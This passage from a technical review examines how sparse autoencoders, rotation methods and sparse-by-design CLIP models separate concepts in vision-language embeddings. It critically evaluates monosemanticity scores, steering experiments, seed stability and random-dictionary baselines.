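For the three concept directions at 120 degrees in a plane, an autoencoder can have three latents whose encoder and decoder weights match those directions exactly. If $b$ and $c$ are zero, the encoder again computes the thresholded dot product.

| Concepts in the image | Latent activations | Squared length lost in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 at strength 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0% |
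| Concept 1 at strength 1, concept 2 at 0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 16% |
| Concepts 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 25% |

In the second row, the autoencoder reconstructs 84% of the squared length but misses concept 2 entirely, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every concept in the image has an active latent. A top-k rule with $k = 1$ makes the last row worse because it keeps only one of the two latents and loses 75% of the squared length.

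In practice the autoencoder has to learn the right directions, and accurate reconstruction alone isn't enough to identify them. The three directions add up to zero, so $a_1 = -a_2 - a_3$. A dictionary of the reversed directions $-a_1$, $-a_2$ and $-a_3$ can therefore also reconstruct an image of concept 1 perfectly, using two latents at strength 1. The L1 penalty is then twice as high as with the correct dictionary, and this difference steers training to the correct one.

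But that depends on the images. If every image contained exactly two of the three concepts, the reversed dictionary would need fewer active latents, because $a_1 + a_2 = -a_3$ takes only one. The autoencoder would then learn "concept 3 is missing" instead of concepts 1 and 2. If some images contained one concept and others two, an autoencoder with six latents could learn all six directions and rebuild every image with one active latent. It would have twice as many latents as concepts, each perfectly selective. The method finds a short description of the data, which may not match the concepts the model uses.

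### Comparing neurons and latents

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much more selective latents are than the neurons they replace. They trained autoencoders on ImageNet embeddings from several layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14, including its final output, and devised a monosemanticity score that works for neurons and latents alike. For a given unit, rescale its activations so that the lowest over all test images is 0 and the highest is 1, and call the result $\tilde{a}_n$ for image $n$. A separate vision model, DINOv2, supplies the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

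$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, a latent that responds to few images could never score near 1, yet many do. The scores must therefore come from the weighted average that the paper describes in words.

If a latent responds equally to ten koala pictures and to nothing else, and those pictures have a similarity of 0.7 to one another, it scores 0.7. If it also responds to ten truck pictures, which are just as similar to one another but have nothing in common with the koala pictures, the score drops to 0.33 because fewer than half of the pairs show the same kind of thing.

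The table gives the results for CLIP's final output, with an average of about 20 active latents per image. The scores in both rows and the explained variance are for BatchTopK autoencoders.

| | Neurons | 768 latents | 1,536 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 | 49,152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Average score | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
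| Variance explained | 100% | 70% | 75% | 77% | 78% | 79% | 79% |

An autoencoder with no more latents than CLIP has coordinates already does much better than the neurons, so sparsity helps even without extra latents. As width increases, the highest score generally rises, while the average peaks at 3,072 to 6,144 latents and then falls. Part of the rise in the top row occurs because the maximum of 49,152 scores tends to exceed the maximum of 768. A score of 1.00 requires images whose DINOv2 embeddings are nearly identical, so the latents that reach it probably respond to a few near-duplicates.

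Stricter sparsity also raised the scores. Among autoencoders of the Matryoshka type, the average was 0.07 with 50 active latents per image, 0.16 with 20 and 0.37 with one, while the variance explained fell from 75% to 67% and 31%. (The appendix labels these autoencoders as sixteen times as wide as the embedding, but the figures for 20 active latents match the one with 768.)

The gap between neurons and latents comes partly from how the score is calculated. A latent is zero for most images, whereas a neuron, here a CLIP coordinate, has some value for all of them, and after rescaling, an average image gets a weight of about one half. If a neuron's activations are normally distributed over 50,000 images, pairs from its top 1% make up less than 0.03% of the total weight. Even if those 500 images all showed koalas, the score would barely change. The neurons' scores confirm this, averaging 0.0135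 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002, which is what one would get by averaging the similarity of all pairs of images regardless of the neuron. The score therefore shows that latents are selective and neurons aren't, but it doesn't show how much the images that most strongly activate a neuron mix concepts. A fairer control would keep only each neuron's highest activations and set the rest to zero before scoring it.

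Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment. In 1,000 questions, each answered by three people, participants saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score in 79% of questions. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% for the largest differences. The units included both CLIP neurons and latents, but the results are grouped by the difference in score, so they don't show how often people preferred a latent to a neuron.

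### How many latents can steer the model

The images that activate a latent don't show whether it affects CLIP's output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* by changing latents and observing how the predictions changed. They used sparse autoencoders to decompose the residual stream, the vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to, at every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. Each autoencoder had 49,152 latents for a 768-dimensional stream. Some used the L1 penalty and others used a top-k rule.

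They steered with a latent by setting its activation to a fixed high value in every patch of an image and running the rest of the network. They then compared the probabilities that CLIP assigned to 5,000 words before and after. Steerability is the sum of the squared changes in probability, averaged over images. It is close to 1 if the latent moves all the probability to one previously unlikely word, and close to $1/n$ if it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ such words.

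Joseph and colleagues sampled 12,000 latents from the last layer and found that 1,322 (11%) had a steerability above 0.10. About 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. The threshold is lenient, since a latent can pass it while spreading probability over nine words. The measure also ignores what the words mean, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally, an example Joseph and colleagues give, would score about 0.5. Conversely, a latent can fall below the threshold because the vocabulary has no word for its concept. One latent raised the probabilities of "sand", "desert" and "beach" together, with none of them dominant.

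About the same share of the original neurons was steerable, so latents are not individually easier to steer with; there are just many more of them. When Joseph and colleagues tried a quarter of each, the 192 neurons reached about 50 of the 5,000 words, and the more than 12,000 latents reached about 550. That is about one word for every four neurons and one for every 22 latents.

Switching off latents removed an unwanted concept more effectively than switching off neurons. In a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP's classification of gender depends partly on whether the person is blond. When Joseph and colleagues switched off the latents that were more active for blond people, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers. Switching off neurons selected in the same way raised it to 78.9% at most. The percentages imply a group of 180 images, so the gains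 were six images for latents and two for neurons. The gap was larger when the researchers accepted small losses in the other groups, with accuracy reaching 86.7% for latents and 80.6% for neurons. Switching off random latents had almost no effect.

Latents also influence models built on top of CLIP. LLaVA, for example, passes a CLIP encoder's patch embeddings to a language model. Pach and colleagues increased the activation of single latents in those embeddings while LLaVA described a blank white image in one word. The similarity between that word and the images that most strongly activate the latent rose from 0.21 to 0.26 on average. For comparison, ImageNet pictures have a similarity of 0.28 to their own class name and 0.19 to a random one.

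### Latents for images, text or both

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK autoencoders on image and text embeddings together, for CLIP and three other vision-language models. They gave each latent a modality score, its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. The score is near 1 for a latent that responds mainly to images and near 0 for one that responds mainly to text. In all four models, almost every latent was active almost exclusively for one or the other, although CLIP embeds images and captions in one space and a latent for "dog" might be expected to respond to both.

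The score barely distinguishes a latent that ignores text from one that fires for both images and text but ten times as strongly for images, which gets 0.91. Still, the result makes sense given CLIP's modality gap. One latent can reconstruct the embeddings of dog pictures on its own by combining "dog" with the typical offset of an image, and a different latent can do the same for captions about dogs.

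An image latent and a text latent for the same concept may have nearly the same direction, even if they never fire for the same input. Let $u$ be the direction that separates images from text, and suppose the image latent's direction is $0.96\,\text{dog} + 0.28\,u$ and the text latent's is $0.96\,\text{dog} - 0.28\,u$. Their cosine is 0.84. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many latents that respond to only one modality but are almost perpendicular to the directions that encode modality. They conclude that these latents carry meaning shared by images and text.

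To find the pairs, they multiply two quantities for every image latent $i$ and text latent $j$:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{z}_i^{\,\text{image}}\;\hat{z}_j^{\,\text{text}}\right]\cdot\cos(i, j)$$

The average covers matching image-caption pairs, and the cosine compares the directions the two latents write. This bridge score is high when both latents are strongly active on matching pairs and point in the same direction. It has the same form as Costa and Tolooshams's effective interference, but here overlap is useful because it raises the cosine between an image and its caption.

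The split between images and text can make a latent's name harder to check. Researchers often name a latent after the word whose text embedding is closest to its direction. If the latent never fires for text, they cannot confirm the name by checking which words activate it and must rely on images alone.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

A fixed $k$ forces one level of detail on every image. Matryoshka autoencoders train at several levels at once. The version that Pach and colleagues used reconstructs the embedding separately from the first sixteenth of the latents, the first three sixteenths, the first seven sixteenths, and all of them. The earliest latents take part in every reconstruction, so they should represent broad concepts, and later latents should represent more specific ones.

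Pach and colleagues tested this on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs sorted by biological taxonomy. For each latent, they took the images that activated it most strongly and measured how deep in the taxonomy the last common ancestor of the species shown was. The average depth was 3.3 for the three latents in the first group, 2.9 for the second group, and 3.9, 3.9 and 4.1 for the remaining three groups. Later latents were somewhat more specific on average, but they matched the biological hierarchy only loosely. At equal width, Matryoshka autoencoders mostly had higher monosemanticity scores than plain BatchTopK ones, but explained up to about 3 points less variance in the final output.

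Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the number of active latents instead. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on latents, up to the full width, so the same latents have to reconstruct the input roughly when few are active and precisely when many are. After training, one can choose any $k$, or drop the limit and keep every latent above zero.

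Without a limit, the version that puts more weight on small $k$ left only 0.7% of the variance of CLIP ViT-L/14's image embeddings unexplained, while 83% of its latents were zero. The other 17% of its 6,144 latents is about 1,050 active latents, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding. Almost any 768 independent directions can rebuild such an embedding if their coefficients can take either sign, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the directions are the right ones. The small values of $k$ are more relevant to interpretation. Zaigrajew and colleagues used CLIP's text embeddings to match the decoder's directions to a vocabulary and verified over 120 concepts, a small fraction of the thousands of latents available.

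### Changing the axes without adding dimensions

*Conceptualizing Embeddings* puts forward the opposite hypothesis, that most of the entanglement in these embeddings is only apparent and comes from badly chosen axes. Its method, CEDAR, subtracts the mean embedding $b$, applies an orthogonal matrix $U$, keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values and rotates back:

$$\hat{y} = U^{-1}\,\Pi_k\left(U(y-b)\right) + b$$

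Here $\Pi_k$ sets all but the $k$ selected coordinates to zero. Training changes only $U$, to minimize the error. It starts with all coordinates, gradually lowers $k$ to 10, and then draws $k$ at random between 1 and 19. To keep $U$ orthogonal, CEDAR writes it as $\exp(M - M^{\top})$ for an unrestricted matrix $M$. The rotation is invertible, so only the selection of $k$ coordinates loses information.

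The CEDAR paper compares its method with autoencoders on CLIP ViT-L/14. The autoencoders have 6,144 latents, while CEDAR has only the original 768 coordinates. The comparison counts how many latents or coordinates remain active when each method's threshold is set to leave a fixed share of the variance unexplained.

| Variance unexplained | CEDAR | Top-k | BatchTopK | Matryoshka (Zaigrajew and colleagues) |
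|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 5.4 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 25% | 11.5 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 8.1 |

CEDAR's rotation does impressively well to keep up with autoencoders that have eight times as many latents, but it falls behind as the reconstruction gets more accurate. Reducing the error from 35% to 25% multiplies CEDAR's active coordinates by 4.3 and those of the autoencoders by 2.4 to 2.6. One would expect this if the most prominent concepts have nearly perpendicular directions and the finer ones are crowded. It doesn't prove crowding, because a large dictionary can also use fewer terms by giving a common combination of concepts its own latent, as in the six-latent example. The comparison may also favor CEDAR, which trained with fewer than 20 active coordinates, while the top-k and BatchTopK autoencoders trained with 64 and 32 and had to drop most of them.

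More importantly, a rotation can pass this test even in a crowded space. In the earlier example of three concepts in a plane, with one concept in each image, a rotation that aligns the first axis with concept 1 recovers that concept exactly when only the largest coordinate is kept. Concepts 2 and 3 both fall mainly on the second axis, at +0.87 and −0.87, and each loses a quarter of its squared length. On average, 17% of the variance is unexplained, which is lower than any result in the table, even though no rotation of a plane can give each of three concepts its own axis. This happens because CEDAR selects coordinates by absolute value, so one axis can represent two concepts that point in opposite directions along it. Elhage and colleagues counted this arrangement as superposition in their toy models.

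The quarter of the variance that CEDAR leaves out also matters for classification. A linear classifier for ImageNet classes, trained on the original embeddings, had a cross-entropy of 2.09 on reconstructions with 25% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to a typical probability of 12% for the correct class. With 35% unexplained, that probability was 3.5%. The autoencoders had similar results, so the detail that all these short descriptions discard includes much of the information that distinguishes classes.

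The human studies in *Conceptualizing Embeddings* favour CEDAR over the Matryoshka autoencoder, but they are small. In one, 23 people compared lists of five concept words for eight images and tended to prefer CEDAR's. In another, 22 people picked the relevant words from a mixed list for eight images and chose more of CEDAR's. They show that CEDAR can find apt words for a few images, but they don't test whether several hundred or several thousand concepts each have an axis.

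The results support a limited version of the hypothesis, in which poor axes account for much of the mixing among the most prominent concepts. They don't show that there is little crowding. One could test this by taking a long list of concepts, including rare ones, and checking on new images whether each can be read from one end of a single axis, with no unrelated concept at the other end.

### Building sparsity into training

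Rotating or expanding an embedding does not change the underlying model, which was not trained to keep its concepts apart. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the model itself. It adds a ReLU after the last layer of each encoder and makes the output much wider. Training otherwise uses CLIP's usual contrastive loss, with no decoder or reconstruction.

The ReLU removes the freedom to rotate the embeddings, because a rotation would generally make some coordinates negative. It also favors using the same coordinates for images and text. With no negative values, the similarity of an image and its caption is a sum of products that are all zero or positive. A coordinate that is active only for images adds nothing to this sum but lengthens the image's vector, which lowers the cosine. Qin and colleagues found that most of the resulting coordinates respond to both images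 and text, unlike the latents of Papadimitriou and colleagues.

Small trial runs showed that both changes are necessary. The ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and extra width helped only with the ReLU. An L1 penalty or a top-k rule made the outputs sparse from the start of training and led to worse models. Qin and colleagues then trained full-size ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, with outputs of 55,296 coordinates. They controlled sparsity by capping the inverse temperature $1/\tau$ in the loss. A cap of 50 left 0.66% of the coordinates active on average, or about 365, and a cap of 40 left 0.47%, or about 260. The table compares the models' accuracy, in per cent, with that of a dense model.

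| Test | Dense | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 67.1 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| ObjectNet | 75.9 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| COCO, finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

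The 0.66% model scores about one point lower than the dense model on ImageNet but slightly higher on average over the five shifted sets, with 75.4% against 74.6%. By the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted, its effective robustness is nearly 2 points higher. Most of that gain comes from ImageNet-A. The gain can't safely be credited to sparsity, because there is only one model of each kind and the sparse image encoders have 14% more parameters. But these models show that a CLIP model can have sparse, largely readable outputs and keep its robustness.

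Retrieval scores fall more, by 2 to 6 points. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of an image, while COCO's captions usually mention several things. If so, this would be a new form of the dilution that affects ordinary CLIP embeddings of crowded scenes.

The sparse coordinates are also more coherent than the latents of existing autoencoders by one measure, the average similarity of images that activate the same unit. On ImageNet, this similarity was 0.55 to 0.56 for the sparse coordinates, compared with 0.52 for two published CLIP autoencoders and 0.49 for images in general. The differences are modest, and some coordinates remain mixed. One, for example, responds to both dog rose flowers and rose hips, the plant's fruit.

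Sparse CLIP doesn't help explain an existing model, because its coordinates belong to a different network that was trained differently. Qin and colleagues say that insights from it don't carry over directly to dense CLIP models.

### Why the number of latents is not a count of concepts

Researchers choose the number of latents in an autoencoder before training, so that number doesn't measure how many concepts CLIP has. Pach and colleagues used from 768 to 49,152 latents for the same CLIP embeddings. Sparse CLIP has 55,296 coordinates because a larger output wouldn't fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on each graphics processor.

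The number of latents in use is not a reliable count of concepts, because surplus latents can be used too. In the three-concept example, an autoencoder with six latents uses all six. In real autoencoders, usage is very uneven. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that 512 of 4,096 latents accounted for about 99% of the total activation in one model, but any cut-off for which latents to count is again a choice. They also found that changing the proportion of images to text among the training embeddings changed the number of latents devoted to each, although the model was the same and the most active latents stayed similar.

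The number of active latents per image is no more informative. In one set of autoencoders that Joseph and colleagues trained on the first layer of CLIP, reducing the L1 penalty tenfold raised the average number of active latents per patch from 57 to 598, even though the patches were the same.

Pach and colleagues offer some evidence that their 12,278 latents are at least distinct. Of the 75 million possible pairs, only about 16,000 have any image in common among the 16 that activate each latent most strongly. However, roughly 15,000 pairs would share an image if each latent's 16 were drawn at random from ImageNet's training set. Latents without shared images can also represent the same concept, since two that both respond to dogs could easily have 16 different dogs each.

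Reconstruction quality also does not show how many latents are enough. In the autoencoders of Pach and colleagues, increasing the number of latents from 768 to 3,072 raised the variance explained from 70% to 77%, and increasing it to 49,152 added only 2 percentage points. A few thousand latents may still be too few, because a concept that appears at full strength in one image in 10,000 contributes about 0.01% of the variance. A dictionary could therefore miss hundreds of such concepts with little change in the variance explained.

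## Tests of whether the separated concepts are real

A latent can respond to one recognisable concept and still be poor evidence of how the model works. It may appear in only one training run of the autoencoder, or a random dictionary may contain latents that look just as good. It may also respond to something that merely occurs with the concept it is labelled as. Researchers have tested for these problems, but more often on language models and other vision encoders than on CLIP.

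### Retraining with another seed

If a latent reflects something in the encoder, an autoencoder trained on the same activations from a different random seed should have a latent that does the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that learns from images and captions with a different loss. In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders on COCO photographs, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired every sampled latent with one in each of the other four autoencoders. The pairing is one-to-one and maximizes the overall agreement between decoder directions.

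Li then removed a latent's contribution from every token and ran the rest of the encoder. This changes the encoder's output by some amount $\delta$, and removing the partner instead changes it by $\delta'$. The error, summed over 500 images that the autoencoders had not seen, is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A partner whose removal has the right effect at half the size just passes.

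| Encoder and layer | Latents | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass with all four partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

Coincidence can't explain the passes, because none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents.

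Most failures occur because the second autoencoder has no latent that closely matches the first's. In DINOv2's layer 6, four out of five pairs had a cosine of 0.7 or less between their decoder directions or between their encoder weights, and none of those pairs passed. A weighted sum of all the second autoencoder's latents, fitted to reproduce the first's latent, could capture a concept split over several latents, but it allowed at most 11 of the weakly matched pairs to pass in any setting.

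Similar directions are not enough either, since 208 of the 512 well-matched pairs in that layer also failed. Let $c$ be the cosine between two decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' activations across image tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The error in what they add to the layer, before the rest of the encoder processes it, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Two equally strong latents with $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$ have an error of 0.29, which is already too high. The formula correctly predicted the full test's result for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

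Wider dictionaries seem to be less stable. Li developed the test on a dictionary of 6,144 latents for DINOv2's layer 11, where 41% of pairs passed. With half as many latents, 70% passed. These autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, each used 80 to 100 times, so a larger training set might give more stable latents.

Li also tried to name latents after COCO's object categories, but fewer than one in ten had a category that covered at least half of the latent's activation and did so again on new images. In 30 pairs, both latents had names but removing one had a different effect from removing the other. The names matched in 29 of these pairs. The sample is small, but it shows that two latents can have the same label and affect the encoder differently.

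### Random dictionaries

Passing an interpretability test means little if a partly random autoencoder would also pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such baselines for the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In two of them, they fixed either the decoder or the encoder weights at random values and trained the rest. In the third, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token.

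| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The softer version also did nearly as well as the fully trained autoencoder on automated interpretability. In that test, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from the text that activates it, and a second copy uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the softer version and 90% for the fully trained autoencoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

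The baselines match trained autoencoders less closely than Korznikov and colleagues conclude. No single baseline does well on everything, and the scale of the editing score makes the weaker ones look better than they are. In that test, an edit should, for instance, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the city's language. The score averages success at these two goals, so an edit that changed nothing would get about 0.5, only slightly less than the random decoder's 0.55.

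The softer baseline matches the trained autoencoder at editing, but its directions are not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along something learned in training, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with a given concept by only 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68.

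Over three seeds, trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing, so they learn something the baselines don't. But the margins are small, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that any particular latent captures a real concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

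For CLIP, they only compared images by eye. Using autoencoders that Joseph and colleagues had trained on four layers of ViT-B/32, they compared the images that activate rarely used latents with those from untrained copies. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

Comparing latents with neurons gives more favourable evidence. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well a unit's activations separate labelled concepts in language models. On DBpedia, a set of texts in 14 classes, the average score in Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.41 for neurons to 0.68 for an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. Latents also made it easier to remove one concept without harming others, but this depended on the removal method. They beat neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons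 when the method weakened activations according to how typical they were of the concept, but in only 19 of 40 when it switched units off completely.

As with the monosemanticity score, some of this gain may come from sparsity alone. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score if all its activations come from one class, so a latent that fires only once counts as perfectly separated. Applying the score to a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity would show how much of the gain comes from sparsity.

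### Recovering concepts that are known to exist

Researchers can use artificial data to check directly whether an autoencoder finds the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random concept directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 concepts active at a time, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents. When all concepts were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The three other types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. For example, only three of the 3,200 concept directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

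This test is hard because the data are right at the limit of what one can expect to decode. By the compressed-sensing rule $k \ln(n/k)$, 20 active concepts out of 3,200 require a width of about 100. But the top-k autoencoder succeeded, which shows that the directions could be recovered.

In a second version, some concepts were thousands of times more common than others, as one would expect in real data. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k autoencoder recovered 43% of the concepts and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. Missing the rare concepts barely affects the reconstruction because they account for so little of the activity in these data. The most common 9% of concepts account for about 59% of all activity, while the rarest 57% account for little more than 1%.

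The top-k design's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma's activations, where the partly random versions again performed almost as well as the trained one, so it may not carry over to CLIP either.

### Matching latents to human annotations

Nobody has a list of the concepts in CLIP, but people have labelled what is in many images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared such labels with the latents of autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. They treat each latent as simply on or off and measure its agreement with a label by the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of its images that have the label) and recall $R$ (the share of labelled images that activate it):

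$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose 100 photographs show a bird with a striped belly. One latent fires for 60 of them and another for the other 40, and neither fires for anything else. They score 0.75 and 0.57 separately but 1 together. Klotz and colleagues allow for concepts that an autoencoder has split like this by adding latents one at a time as long as the combined score improves. A larger dictionary offers more combinations that fit by chance, so they subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder gets with the same procedure.

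Even a perfect match can be misleading. If only one species in the collection has a striped belly, a latent for that species will match the label without representing stripes. Klotz and colleagues therefore made synthetic pairs of images that differ in a single attribute or object, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. For a set of latents matched to the added attribute, the response to one pair is

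$$\delta_{\text{add}} = b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}$$

where $b$ is 1 if any latent in the set is active and 0 otherwise. It should be 1 for an attribute that somebody adds, and the corresponding value for a removed attribute should be −1. A latent for the species would probably stay the same and give 0.

Of the measures Klotz and colleagues examined, only these two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Increasing the number of latents improved the match with labels but tended to worsen the response to edited images, and they recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This may be because a wide dictionary has many narrow latents that can be combined to match a label. For example, latents for several striped species can together match "striped belly" on ordinary photographs even if none of them responds when the stripes appear on a different bird.

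This is the most direct test so far that includes CLIP, but like the concept counts on Broden, it only covers annotated concepts. It also requires edited images that differ only in the concept being tested, which is hard to guarantee when a generator produces them.

### Measures that disagree

Sparse autoencoders assume that each concept is a direction. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the usual measures of a good dictionary agree with one another, which is narrower than testing that assumption, despite the title. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of autoencoder on patch embeddings from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using three image collections, for nine combinations of model and collection per type.

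In their own measure, one model captions each part of an image, and a language model uses the captions and a latent's activations to infer what the latent responds to. The language model then predicts the latent's activation on ten other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For one autoencoder, the score was 0.35 with the right captions and about zero with shuffled ones. In a small survey with 16 participants, two latents and 14 usable images, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

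The table averages each type's results over the nine combinations. The matching-pursuit type chooses its active latents one after another.

| Type of autoencoder | Latents active | Variance explained | Monosemanticity score | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 50% | 96% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Top-k | 20% | 94% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Matching pursuit ranks last by monosemanticity score in all nine combinations but first by caption score in six, so the two measures would often lead to opposite choices of autoencoder. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind can establish that latents are interpretable. However, autoencoders with half their latents active are hardly sparse, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the dictionaries people would normally use.

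### When a concept is not a single direction

A concept might need two or more dimensions instead of a single direction, and disagreement between measures doesn't show which is the case. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that describe such multidimensional concepts. For example, suppose a model represents hue as a position on a circle that runs from red through green and blue back to red. Eight latents spaced evenly around the circle would each respond to one range of hues, and each would look like a clean concept. No hue is more than 22.5 degrees from the nearest latent, so a single active latent always reproduces at least 85% of the squared length of the hue's vector. A researcher would therefore count eight concepts, although the model represents one two-dimensional quantity.

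A second training run might place its eight latents halfway between the first ones. Neighbouring directions from the two runs would then be close, with a cosine of 0.92, but if only the nearest latent is active for each image, their activations would have a cosine of just 0.5. Li's formula then gives an error of about 1.1, more than four times the limit. The latents would fail the seed test even though both dictionaries describe the circle equally well.

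One could test linearity by varying a property such as hue in otherwise identical images and checking whether the embeddings move along a line or a curve. One could also fit a direction for "red" on pictures of cars and check whether it identifies red in pictures of flowers.

### Can different dictionaries all be useful?

The hue example supports a common-sense defence of sparse autoencoders, that two different dictionaries can both be good descriptions. Some of the evidence fits this. Li cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of latents span the same subspaces in different runs even when the individual latents differ. Li also notes that in the study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, the most active latents on SigLIP embeddings were stable across five autoencoders.

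Korznikov and colleagues object that it isn't enough for a group of latents to be meaningful, because people label, steer and remove latents one at a time. They also found that using groups instead of single latents helped only slightly against random baselines. With the five best latents for a concept, trained autoencoders were 3% to 8% more accurate than the best partly random ones.

The strength of this objection depends on the purpose. Switching off latents for blond hair, as Joseph and colleagues did, can make CLIP classify gender more accurately whether or not another seed would have found the same latents. But the claim that CLIP itself has a separate unit of representation for blond hair depends at least partly on whether other seeds find the same latents, so a latent that appears in only one run is poor evidence for it, however clear its images are.

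### One patch or the whole image

A latent's label also doesn't show how much of the image the latent depends on. A latent called "water" might respond to the texture of a single patch or to a whole seaside scene. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro and colleagues (2026) call this property information scope and, for autoencoders used on CLIP, treat it separately from a latent's meaning.

The scores also depend on whether latents are rated on patches or whole images. To rate a patch latent on whole images, Chiaburu and colleagues take its highest activation in any patch. If a latent were active in 0.8% of patches, scattered at random, it would be active somewhere in about 87% of images with 256 patches each. A latent that is very selective among patches can therefore seem to respond to almost every image, which may be one reason patch autoencoders have much lower monosemanticity scores than those trained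 on whole-image embeddings.

The location of an active patch doesn't show whether a latent responds to that patch's own content, because attention has already mixed in information from elsewhere in the image. A better test would be to keep the patch and replace its surroundings. If the latent still activates, it is responding to the patch itself rather than to the rest of the image.

### When the same concepts look different

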